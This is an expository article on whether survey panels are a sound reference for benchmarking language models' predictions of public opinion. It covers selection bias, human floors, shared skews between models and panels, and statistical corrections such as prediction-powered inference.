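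Adding questions of the same kind does not help, because ρ depends on who is in the panel and how the developers built the model. A similar problem affects benchmarks in which one model judges others. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 systematically favoured models from its own provider when it was the judge, and that more data from the same judge could not remove this bias.

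### The SubPOP experiment

The SubPOP experiment provides a set of real scores to compare with panel errors. Suh and colleagues wanted to know whether training on survey results would make a model better at predicting the answers to new questions:

1. They computed the weighted answers of 22 groups, such as men, Southerners, Republicans and Muslims, to 3,229 American Trends Panel (ATP) questions. This gave about 70,000 combinations of group and question.
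2. They took four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in versions that no one had yet trained to follow instructions. The prompt stated the group as the answer to an earlier survey question and then asked the new one.
3. They adjusted a small number of added parameters to bring the model's answer probabilities closer to the group's recorded shares. The quantity they minimised, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two match exactly.
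4. They tested the models on OpinionQA questions from other ATP polls and on questions from the General Social Survey (GSS). They also searched the training set for questions with the same meaning as a test question.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

| | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
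| Four models after training | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.096 to 0.121 |
| Human respondents redrawn at random | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For people aged 18 to 29, it closed 55% of the gap between the smallest model's distance before training and the human figure.

Comparing these distances with panel errors requires knowing whether they are normalised. The formula in the paper's appendix does not divide by N − 1, but the values suggest that the team did. If the shares on a four-option question are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a uniform guess is 0.75 away without the division and 0.25 away with it. An average of 0.178 would be very low for unnormalised distances. Santurkar and colleagues, who did divide, report scores equivalent to distances of about 0.18 to 0.23 for models without feedback training, measured against five ideological groups. Suh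 and colleagues' zero-shot prompts gave 0.14 to 0.21, though with different questions and models.

In Pew's 2021 comparison, probability-based panels had an average error of 2.6 points, which is a distance of 0.026 on a yes/no question. On a four-option question, an average error of 2.6 points per option means that about 5% of the answers are under the wrong option. The distance is then 0.017 if those answers are all off by one option and 0.052 if they are all at the opposite end of the scale. If e is roughly 0.026, the gap between two models can change by up to 2e, or 0.052.

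Training reduced the smallest model's distance by 0.067, from 0.173 to 0.106, which is too much for a panel error of this size to explain. It reduced the largest model's distance by 0.044, so the limit alone does not guarantee that this improvement is real. The four trained models differ by at most 0.012, and an average panel error of 0.6 points could erase that difference in the worst case, so these scores are a poor basis for choosing among them.

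The 2.6 points come from factual questions asked of all adults. Errors on opinion questions could well be smaller, and errors within groups could well be larger, so these comparisons show only the rough scale of the problem.

### What the human floor leaves out

Suh and colleagues treat 0.031 as a lower bound, the smallest distance from the survey's answers that anyone could expect. They estimated it with a bootstrap, which estimates variation due to chance by resampling the same data. For each group, they drew as many respondents as the group contained, with replacement, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. They then recomputed the weighted answers and averaged their distance from the original answers over all the questions. They did this 1,000 times.

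As with random halves of the respondents, if the panel has too many supporters, the typical redraw does too, so the excess does not add to the distance between the panel and the redraw. The floor therefore includes sampling noise but not selection bias.

Pew Research Center (2026) reports 3,488 respondents, a cumulative response rate of 3% and a margin of error of 1.8 points for its June 2026 ATP survey. On an evenly split yes/no question, redrawing these respondents would give an average distance of about 0.007, whether the 97% who are missing held the same opinions as the 3% who answered or differed from them by 10 points.

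A model that knew the public's opinions perfectly would score at about the floor only if the panel had no selection bias. In OpinionQA, the floor for White respondents is 0.012. If the panel's figures for them were 2.6 points off on yes/no questions, a perfect model would have an average distance of about 0.027 and would seem to have plenty of room for improvement. For a group with a floor of 0.031, the same bias would raise the perfect model's distance to only about 0.038, because the noise is already larger. Selection bias therefore matters most, relative to noise, in the large groups, which have the lowest floors. A model can also score below the floor by reproducing the panel's recorded shares, including their errors.

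A larger sample lowers the floor but does not reduce the bias, so a benchmark builder who chose the survey with the lowest floor could end up with a very large and badly skewed one.

### How accurate are newer models?

Panel errors matter less for a model that is far from the answers than for one that is close. On many questions, models from 2025 and 2026 are still much further off than a good panel is likely to be.

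In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three sets of opinion questions. When the models stated a percentage for each option, an average of 28.8% of their answers would have had to move to another option to match the human answers. On the World Values Survey, three open models scored 0.843 to 0.875 with stated percentages, but only 0.765 to 0.804 with the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. The choice of method therefore changed a model's score by 0.06 to 0.11, more than a panel error of 2 or 3 percentage points could change it.

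Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They asked it for the overall shares on six yes/no-type questions from ATP polls:

| Question | Survey | Jev | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women are similar in workplace abilities | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 points |
| Has medical debt | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 points |
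| Political division in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 points |
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 points |
| Public education in 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Men and women are similar in parenting | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 points |

The average error is 10.6 points. No plausible ATP error would make the predictions for parenting or public education good. The two smallest errors are harder to interpret because they are about the size of a typical panel error. Jev could be almost exactly right on medical debt, or off by 4 or 5 points.

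Polls may be least useful for comparing models on familiar questions, if models generally come closest to the polls there. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that a simulation called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on voting for Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the report through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a reason to stress the failures.

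### Do models share the panel's skew?

The formula with ρ shows that a shared skew would make models look too accurate. There is reason to expect a shared skew because developers train models largely on internet text and then on human raters' judgements.

*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) likens the internet text used to train models to the list from which a survey draws its sample. English-speaking, educated and affluent people write a disproportionate share of this text, so the article predicts that models will simulate rural people and speakers of minority languages less accurately. It does not measure how much of this skew appears in the models' answers.

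Raters could add their own skew. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback resembled liberal, educated and wealthy Americans more than models without this training did. They list paid online workers among the people whose views shape a model, and some of these workers probably also take surveys for money. Users who compare chatbots are unrepresentative too. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76.3% of prompts in a sample of 600 conversations from the Arena platform were in English, although English speakers are an estimated 25.9% of internet users.

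The closest evidence on survey answers comes from Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They gave two models descriptions of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Compared with the real respondents, Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated interest in politics by 0.79 standard deviations and GPT-5-mini by 0.64. Online panels also tend to overrepresent people interested in politics, so both models would probably have looked more accurate against such a panel. The European Social Survey uses random samples, but it also depends on people agreeing to take part. If it overstates political interest as well, the models' true errors are larger.

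Models might overstate political interest because they are too positive about everything, rather than because of who writes online or joins panels. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared simulated Americans with a US survey on participation in the arts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek overstated the popularity of 10, 13 and 14 of 17 music genres, respectively. A panel of politically engaged people would not necessarily share that error.

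On some subjects, the panel and the model may even be skewed in opposite directions. Pew's opt-in samples had too many people with low incomes, whereas the opinions of feedback-trained models resembled those of wealthy people. On questions about household finances, such a model could score worse for predicting fewer money problems than the panel reports, even if its prediction is right for the population. A shared skew is therefore more plausible for questions about politics than about money.

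*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* reports a test in which a model did poorly at predicting which groups would be underrepresented in an online survey of Floridians about Hurricane Milton. The model ranked the groups using only the published research on disaster surveys. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual gaps was 0.12, close to no relationship. It ranked Black respondents as the most underrepresented, although their share of the sample was within a percentage point of their share of the population. It also did not predict that people with a disability would be 29.1% of the sample but 14.0% of the population. The model and the panel could still share a skew, because a model can reproduce an error without being able to describe it.

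No published study appears to have measured ρ for language models and online panels, so the shared skew remains an inference. Measuring ρ requires the errors of a panel and a model on the same questions. Researchers can use official figures to calculate these errors only for factual questions, and a model may have memorised the figures during training.

### Scores for groups

Researchers often use group scores to claim that a model predicts some groups' opinions better than others'. On the OpinionQA questions, the predictions of the largest model in SubPOP were 0.118 from Democrats' answers and 0.174 from Republicans' before training. After training, the distances were 0.079 and 0.093. The remaining gap of 0.014 could mean the model still predicts Republicans less well. It could also come from the panel, if its Republican members differ from other Republicans by a point or two more than its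 Democratic members differ from other Democrats.

Selection within parties can also give a model that stereotypes partisans a better score than an accurate one. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, but the panel attracts committed partisans and its figures are 70% and 35%. Measured against the panel, a model that predicts 75% and 30% is off by 5 points for each party, while a model with the correct figures is off by 5 points for Democrats and 10 for Republicans. The stereotyping model scores better, although its true errors are 10 and 15 points.

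Models exaggerate differences between groups. In tests by Chen and colleagues, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, the simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Suchecki and Florès found that background details accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in simulated answers as in real ones. Both comparisons use surveys that recruit at random and rely heavily on interviews, and the exaggeration is far too large for selection bias to explain. If the reference were a panel of committed partisans, the exaggeration would look smaller, because the real answers would also differ more by party.

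The shape of the reference distribution also affects group scores. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the model OLMo-3.1-32B matched their answers, without naming any country in the prompt. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, as are the percentages the model outputs.

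Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, had already found this pattern in older models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and shuffled the order of the options. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census data than to a uniform distribution. The groups the models seemed to represent best were those whose answers were closest to uniform.

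Respondents who click at random can create the same illusion. If they make up 10% of a group, they move its reference distribution a tenth of the way towards uniform, which brings it 10% closer to a uniform guess. In opt-in samples, bogus respondents are especially common among people who say they are young or Hispanic. A model with flat predictions could therefore appear to predict those groups' opinions better than it does.

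### Training a model on skewed answers

Training a model on panel data pushes it toward the panel's errors. If the panel estimate of support for a policy is 56% when actual support is 50%, a model that fits the panel data perfectly will predict 56%.

Testing on new questions may not reveal that a model has learned the panel's skew, because the same people may have answered both the training and test questions. In OpinionQA, the test questions include poll 92, and the training data include polls 91 and 93. The model has learned from the answers of many people who also answered the test questions. If these people trust institutions more than the public does, a model can learn to predict high trust in general and score higher on every new question about trust.

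Poll 91 appears in the training data under the title "Benchmark study". It is apparently the ATP's part of Pew's 2021 comparison of survey panels with official figures, in which every probability-based panel overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points. If the turnout question passed the team's filters, the model was trained to reproduce a figure that survey researchers knew was too high.

The GSS results are the best evidence that SubPOP's gains do not come mainly from learning the peculiarities of Pew's panelists, because the GSS has its own respondents. Training reduced the largest model's distance by 0.064 on GSS questions, compared with 0.044 on OpinionQA. If the model had mostly learned those peculiarities, the improvement should have been smaller on the GSS. Its distance for Republicans also fell on the GSS, from 0.187 to 0.093. But both surveys include only people who agreed to take part,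 so this test cannot detect a skew that they share.

The order of trained and untrained models reversed when they were tested on a very different set of people. On the social media polls collected by Mao and colleagues, the largest SubPOP model scored 0.805, compared with 0.844 for a general-purpose version of the same model. The change in respondents may not be the reason. The test asked all the models to reason step by step and return a formatted list of percentages. The general-purpose versions could follow instructions, while the SubPOP models had learned only to pick an answer letter.

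More training data could make the problem worse. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of the smaller models would need 25 times as much data to get down to a distance of 0.07. That would take about 80,000 questions. The ATP runs about 20 surveys a year, with roughly 60 usable questions in each, so Pew would need more than 60 years to ask the additional questions. A developer who wanted the data sooner would probably turn to opt-in surveys, which are cheaper and usually less accurate.

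### Predicting the survey instead of the public

A benchmark builder can avoid the problem of a skewed reference by changing what the model has to predict. Wu and Xiao ask the model to predict the recorded answer of a person drawn at random from a particular group of survey respondents, with survey weights applied. Their prompt names the ATP poll and asks for the respondent's recorded choice rather than the most correct or socially desirable answer.

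With this target, a difference between the panel and the public does not make the score wrong, because the benchmark measures only how well a model predicts the panel's answers. Jev's error of 13.3 points on retirement accounts is its distance from those answers. If the target were the public, the error would be uncertain. One of Pew's probability-based panels overstated ownership of retirement accounts by about 3 points in 2021. If the 2019 poll that Wu and Xiao used did the same, Jev's error would be more than 16 points.

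This definition is sound and suits some uses very well. A pollster who wants to test a questionnaire before sending it to a panel needs to know how that panel will answer. Even the ranking task that Bafna and colleagues describe, in which a model helps choose among possible questions, concerns the answers the survey will record.

Under this definition, a high score no longer means that a model can predict what the public thinks, which is the claim most readers care about. The definition also makes knowledge of the panel a legitimate skill. A model that recognises a panel and adjusts for its habits deserves credit for predicting the panel's answers, but the same adjustment would make it worse at predicting the population. Wu and Xiao tested for this kind of recognition by removing the survey's name and item codes from some prompts. On the question about abilities in the workplace, Jev used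 respondents' other answers less accurately without the name and codes. Removing them made no clear difference on two questions about finances.

Scores from different surveys also stop measuring the same thing. Suppose two surveys ask US adults an identical question and their results are 8 points apart. A single prediction must miss at least one of those results by 4 points or more. If the target is public opinion, at least one survey must also be off by 4 points or more, and researchers have a reason to find out which. If the target is instead each survey's recorded answers, both surveys are correct by definition, and a model can predict both results without contradicting itself.

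## How can the human answers be checked, and can they correct a model?

When two surveys of public opinion produce different results, a benchmark builder needs a way to measure the errors in each. Some checks use data from a single survey and detect only random error, while others use outside evidence and can reveal that the respondents don't represent the public.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
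|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | The survey's own data | Sampling noise | Any skew that both halves share |
| Other survey weights | Each respondent's answers and background | Rankings that depend on the choice of weights | Differences that no set of weights covers |
| A second survey | The same question, asked of people recruited another way | Differences due to recruitment or method | Errors that both surveys share |
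| Official figures | Factual questions in the same questionnaire | Errors in who answered, and false answers | Errors on opinions unrelated to those facts |

### Splitting the respondents in half

Researchers can split a survey's respondents at random into two halves, compute the results in each, and measure how well the halves agree. Bafna and colleagues did this for the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. Their main aim was to test whether a model can rank possible survey questions before anyone answers them:

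1. They gave GPT-4.1 the background of each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey, along with that person's answers to 258 questions.
2. The model answered 22 questions from the 2026 survey as each of these people. Nine were entirely new, three had new answer options, and ten had appeared in the 2024 survey but, with one exception, not in the 2025 one.
3. On 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, the team publicly registered the predictions and the tests it would run.
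4. Once 1,161 people had answered, the team compared the model's ranking of the questions with the real one.

The model could not have memorised the answers because they did not exist yet. After the main analysis, the team added a split-half test, randomly dividing the 2026 respondents 1,000 times. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Questions ranked by | One half of respondents and the other | Model and one half |
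|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Spread of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The average answers rank almost identically in the two halves of the sample, so sampling noise cannot explain why the model reaches only 0.71. Conservatives and liberals hardly disagreed about windows, walking and local shops, so the human ranking of the gaps between them is mostly noise and a poor test of any model. The ranking for employment is also noisy, partly because only 51 respondents were unemployed.

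A model can agree with one half of the respondents better than the other half does, because its prediction contains no sampling noise. On the conservative–liberal gap, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on answers from 2024 reached a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.35 between the two halves. If two halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full sample is about 2r/(1 + r), and a perfect prediction would correlate with the full sample at about the square root of that reliability. For r = 0.35 this gives 0.72, so treating 0.35 as the highest possible score would badly underestimate the room for improvement.

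None of these figures would reveal a skewed sample. If the survey had attracted unusually contented residents and every average were too high by the same amount, both halves would still rank the questions in the same order. Repeating the survey with new people wouldn't reveal the skew either if the same kinds of people responded each time. On 44 questions asked in both 2025 and 2026, the two years' rankings of the averages correlated at 0.98, which shows that the results are stable but doesn't rule out a skew that recurs every year.

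### Scoring the same predictions under other weights

Anyone with respondent-level data can recompute the reference distributions with different survey weights and rescore the same predictions. In Pew's 2016 opt-in data, adding political characteristics to the demographic weights lowered estimated support for Barack Obama's health care law from 51% to 46%. A model that predicted 52% would be more accurate than one that predicted 48% under the demographic weights (off by 1 point rather than 3), but less accurate under the fuller weights (off by 6 points rather than 2).

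A benchmark builder could choose several reasonable sets of weights before seeing any scores, then report how often each model ranks first. If the ranking changes with the weights, the survey doesn't show which model is better. A ranking that stays the same is more trustworthy, but every set of weights still relies on the same respondents.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports similar checks on a benchmark of 90 societies. More than 25,000 people, most of them university students, had rated how appropriate 150 everyday behaviors were, such as laughing in a particular place. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted the average rating in each society. The differences they predicted between societies were, on average, less than half as large as the real ones. The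 result held when the researchers gave more weight to averages based on more respondents, and when they left out averages based on very few respondents.

They also tested whether the models did badly because the prompt named a whole society while most respondents were students. In 54 societies with enough students, GPT-5's predictions correlated at 0.28 on average with both the students' ratings and the full sample's. Asking the model specifically about students raised this only to 0.30, so the mismatch explains little of the model's weak performance. Students and other adults in these societies may still have different norms. The students' averages correlated at 0.98 with the full sample's, but this is unsurprising because most of the full sample were students.

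### Asking the same question in a second survey

A second survey that recruits people differently can reveal errors that no reweighting of the first would show. In the Sentience Institute's comparison, for example, support for a ban on sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample and 66% in the sample from Ipsos and other panels. For simple random samples of the same sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the 9-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, even if the weights make the estimates somewhat less precise.

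The choice of sample could easily decide which model wins. A model that predicts 58% would score 0.99 against the Prolific sample and 0.92 against the other one, and those scores would be reversed for a model that predicts 65%. A benchmark builder with only one sample would have no sign that the ranking depended on the choice of sample.

To isolate the effect of recruitment, this comparison needs surveys with the same wording, answer options and dates, and preferably the same mode, such as web or phone. Suh and colleagues tested a model on both the American Trends Panel and the General Social Survey, but the two test sets contained different questions, so a lower score on one could mean that its questions were harder.

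When two surveys disagree, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong. When they agree, that is weak evidence that either is right if both attract the same kinds of people. The opt-in polls that seemed to confirm a religious revival in Britain may have had this problem. Agreement between an opt-in panel and a survey that interviews people at random addresses is stronger evidence, because the two are likely to share fewer errors.

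A second model cannot replace a second survey, because models can agree on how groups rank and still get the groups' ratings wrong. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) compared how warmly three older models and real Americans rated the Democratic Party from 0 to 100. All three models correctly ranked Democrats as warmest, then independents, then Republicans. But real Democrats gave an average rating of 73, while the models predicted 90, 84 and 55.

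### Putting official figures in the questionnaire

Factual questions can help show which sample is unrepresentative if the population figures are known and the same people also answer the opinion questions. The most useful facts are related both to who takes part in the survey and to the opinions in the benchmark. Voter turnout suits a benchmark on politics, and vaccination might suit one on trust in science.

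A figure used for weighting cannot also test the sample, so researchers could weight by some official figures and hold others back, just as developers hold back test questions when they train a model. If turnout is held back and the weighted sample misses it by 8 points, the sample's answers to political questions deserve less trust than the margin of error suggests.

Pew's 2021 comparison already has much of the design needed to test whether model rankings depend on the sample, since its six samples answered both opinion and factual questions. A researcher could score models on the opinion questions against each sample and put more trust in the samples that did well on related factual questions.

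The factual questions could also show whether a model's errors tend to go in the same direction as the panel's. Researchers could register the model's predictions before the official figures exist, so that the model cannot have memorised them, as Bafna and colleagues did with survey answers. Turnout in a coming election would be a good question to use.

### Comparing the model with simpler methods

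Even if the human answers are sound, a model's good score means little when a method without a language model does as well. Bafna and colleagues tried two such baselines, again after the main analysis. One copied the result of the 2025 question with the most similar wording, and the other used the average of the 2025 questions on the same broad subject. When questions were ranked by average answer, the baselines' rankings correlated with the real one at only 0.22 and 0.19, so GPT-4.1 did clearly better at 0.71. But the similar-wording method did better than GPT-4.1 at ranking questions by how much answers varied (0.43 against 0.31) and by the gap between conservatives and liberals (0.35 against 0.08).

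Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a stronger baseline. They tested 37 models on answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to questions about work and organisational change. One of their comparisons was a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that can generate artificial respondents while preserving the distribution of answers to each question and the relationships between questions. They combined six properties, such as distributions and correlations, into one similarity score:

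- The best language model scored 0.81.
- The copula, fitted only to other employees in the survey, scored 0.82.
- The real answers of the 100 employees whom the models were simulating scored 0.89.

The score of 0.81 looks much less impressive next to the copula's. But the copula is not a neutral benchmark for how well a model predicts the population's opinions, because it was fitted to the same survey that supplied the answers used for scoring. If the sample was skewed, reproducing that skew would have raised the copula's score. A language model given only the respondents' profiles would have had less opportunity to do this.

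A stricter test compares the model with the real answers that researchers use to correct it. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, gave each of two models descriptions of about 8,000 fictional Koreans and asked which digital services these people used. They learned a correction from 30% of the respondents to a national survey and tested it on the rest. The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for groups defined by age and sex.

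| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | K-EXAONE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, uncorrected | 18.3 | 15.1 |
| Model's answers, corrected with 30% of real respondents | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| The same real respondents, without a model | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction removed most of the models' error, but using the real answers directly would have worked better except when those answers were scarce. With fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real respondents, depending on the model and year, the corrected panel beat a method that used only real data and pulled noisy group estimates towards more stable ones, though by at most 2.3 points. A correction learned in one year did not beat simple alternatives the next year, such as reusing the previous survey's results.

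Kim and Cho calculated the 3.6-point error by comparing one part of the survey with another, so it excludes any skew common to both parts. The survey recruits households at random and interviews people in person, but it had lost nearly a third of its original households by 2019, when its organisers added new ones. The weights adjust for this loss only on the characteristics they cover.

### Correcting predictions with a sample of real answers

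Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general way to combine a model with human answers. It needs predictions for the whole population, or for a large file that represents it, and real answers from a smaller group called the labelled sample. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the basic formula, which in words is

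estimate = average of f in the population + average of (y − f) in the labelled sample

where y is a person's real answer and f is the model's prediction for that person. Suppose the model predicts 45% support in the population. In a random sample of 500 people, 52% support the policy, but the model's predictions for those same people average 46%. The model is 6 points too low in the sample, so the estimate is 45% + 6, or 51%.

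If the labelled sample is random, the average gap between people's answers (y) and the model's predictions (f) in the sample equals the population average gap, apart from chance. Adding this gap to the population average of f therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the population average of y, however biased the model is. The estimate can also be more precise than one based on the human answers alone, because the sample only has to estimate what the model cannot predict. If well-calibrated predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, n answers combined with the predictions give about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) answers alone. With an R² of 0.10, this is equivalent to having 11% more answers.

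Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two US surveys, using census data as the large file. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size for averages by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. Wei and Zhu say that the method is meant to improve precision and does not make a sample representative.

Many versions of prediction-powered inference multiply the predictions by a factor, λ, that gives poor predictions less influence. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that with the best λ, the gain in precision depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the real answers. This result assumes that researchers choose the labelled cases at random.

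In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on one question about diet and two from the American Trends Panel, about living standards and the Supreme Court. They generated answers with four methods and several models, then used answers from 100 real people to correct them. The errors below are percentages of the true average, not percentage points, and each range covers the four methods.

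| | Average error | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, uncorrected | 35% to 86% | Not applicable |
| Corrected, λ fixed at 1 | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Corrected, λ chosen from the data | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

The best version turned very inaccurate predictions into good estimates, but nearly all of the accuracy came from the 100 people's answers. Adding the model's predictions made those answers about as precise as answers from 101 to 107 people. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were worse than those from the human answers alone.

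Correcting the national average can also increase errors within groups. Tigre and Souto point out that the national correction in this study increased the error for women by 58.5% and reduced it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%.

Krsteski and colleagues drew the 100 people at random from the respondents whose combined answers defined the true average. Their result therefore shows that the method can recover a survey's answers from a small part of that survey, but not that it can recover public opinion if the survey is skewed.

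### What remains if the labelled sample is skewed

The error that remains follows from the formula. Write y(S) and f(S) for the average answer and prediction in the labelled sample, and y(P) and f(P) for the same averages in the population:

1. Apart from chance, the estimate is f(P) + y(S) − f(S).
2. Subtracting the true value, y(P), gives the error: f(P) + y(S) − f(S) − y(P).
3. Rearranging the terms gives [y(S) − f(S)] − [y(P) − f(P)].

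The residual, y − f, is a person's answer minus the model's prediction. The remaining error is the average residual among the people who answered, minus the average residual in the population. It is zero if the model misses by the same amount, on average, in both groups.

The same error can be written as B − A, where B is the ordinary selection bias, y(S) − y(P), and A is the difference between the model's predictions for the sample and for the population, f(S) − f(P). The correction reduces the bias only if A has the same sign as B and is less than twice as large. This means the model must correctly predict the direction in which respondents differ from the public, without predicting a difference twice the actual size or more.

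In the earlier sample, 60% of respondents are graduates, when it should be 40%. Suppose 70% of the graduates and 50% of the others in the sample agree with a policy. The unadjusted result is 62%, but the truth is 53.2%, because the sample has too many graduates and the non-graduates who answered are unusual. The table shows the correction applied with three models.

| Prediction for graduates and for others | Average in population | Average in sample | Estimate, λ = 1 | Estimate, best λ |
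|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 45% | 53% | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| 60% and 60% | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 85% and 25% | 49% | 61% | 50% | 58% |

The model in the first row predicts the 20-point gap found in the sample. Its correction gives 58%, the same as weighting by education, and leaves the same 4.8-point error. The model in the second row predicts the same opinion for everyone, so it removes none of the bias.

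The third model exaggerates the gap between the groups, which Chen and colleagues found language models often do. With λ = 1 it gives 50%, which is closer to the truth than 58% only by luck. If the non-graduates in the sample had been typical, the truth would have been 58%, so the unadjusted result would have been 4 points too high and the corrected one 8 points too low. Choosing λ from the data prevents this overcorrection. The gap in people's answers is a third of the gap in the predictions, so the best λ is 1/3 and the estimate is again 58%.

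Meng's identity shows why a gain in precision barely helps with selection bias. The identity also applies to residuals in place of opinions, so the error depends on the residual's standard deviation and its correlation with whether people answer. Predictions with an R² of 0.10 reduce the standard deviation by about 5%. If the correlation stayed the same, a bias of 5.8 points would fall only to 5.5.

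### A simulation with the skew of an opt-in panel

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this failure using 68,371 ratings that people had given to chatbot replies on a scale from 1 to 100. When people saw several replies, they also chose the one they preferred. The researchers treated all the ratings as the population, so they knew every answer, and drew samples in which rejected replies were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones. They set the skew so that the error in the average rating would match that of a typical opt-in survey panel.

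Over 100 repetitions, the error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference did not fix the problem, because the residuals in the sample differed from those in the population.

With λ = 1, the correction would remove only about 18% of the bias, based on the researchers' figures. People rated chosen replies about 28 points higher than rejected ones, but the model's predicted ratings differed by only about 5 points. Since the bias came entirely from having too many rejected replies, the predictions would capture about 5/28 of it.

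These are ratings of chatbot replies, not survey answers, and the researchers created the skew themselves. But the same thing would happen in an opinion survey if people took part for a reason that affected their answers and that the model could not infer from their age, education or party.

### Adding the chance of answering

Researchers can go further by giving each residual a weight, so that people who were unlikely to answer count for more. Tigre and Souto apply doubly robust estimation in this way. For everyone invited to a survey, they calculate

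m + (R/π) × (y − m)

and average the results. R is 1 if the person answered and 0 if not, and π is the estimated chance of answering. The predicted answer, m, comes from a statistical model that uses the person's background and a language model's prediction. Someone who did not answer contributes only m. Someone who answered, but had a 10% chance of doing so, has their residual counted ten times.

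The method makes three demands on the data:

- Researchers need a complete list of the people they invited, with background information and predictions for those who did not answer.
- Among people who look the same on this information, whether they answer must be unrelated to what they would say.
- Everyone on the list must have some chance of answering.

Tigre and Souto tested the method by hiding some of the real answers given by 2,286 people who had rated the two main US parties from 0 to 100. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on known characteristics, the average error was at most 0.03 points. When it depended on the answer itself, the average error was 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. In further simulations, the estimates were nearly unbiased if either the model of who answers or the model of what they answer was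 right, but some intervals were still too narrow.

The first demand rules out most opt-in panels, because nobody has a list of everyone who saw an advertisement and ignored it. Pew has better records. It knows a great deal about the few panelists who skip a particular survey, but much less about the largest group it loses, the people at sampled addresses who never replied to the first letter.

Without an invitation list, researchers can use propensity weighting, which compares the volunteers with a random-sample survey. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains that the volunteers' data alone cannot correct the bias, so researchers also need outside information about the population. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) uses machine learning to estimate each person's chance of taking part, which allows for more complicated patterns in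 who joins. The method still requires everyone in the population to have some chance of joining.

Kawano and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the labelled cases at random wherever they can, because they cannot tell from the labelled data whether a correction for selection has worked. Random selection is easy for tasks in an AI benchmark, but people can decline to take part in a survey, so even a random sample of addresses produces a partly self-selected sample of answers.
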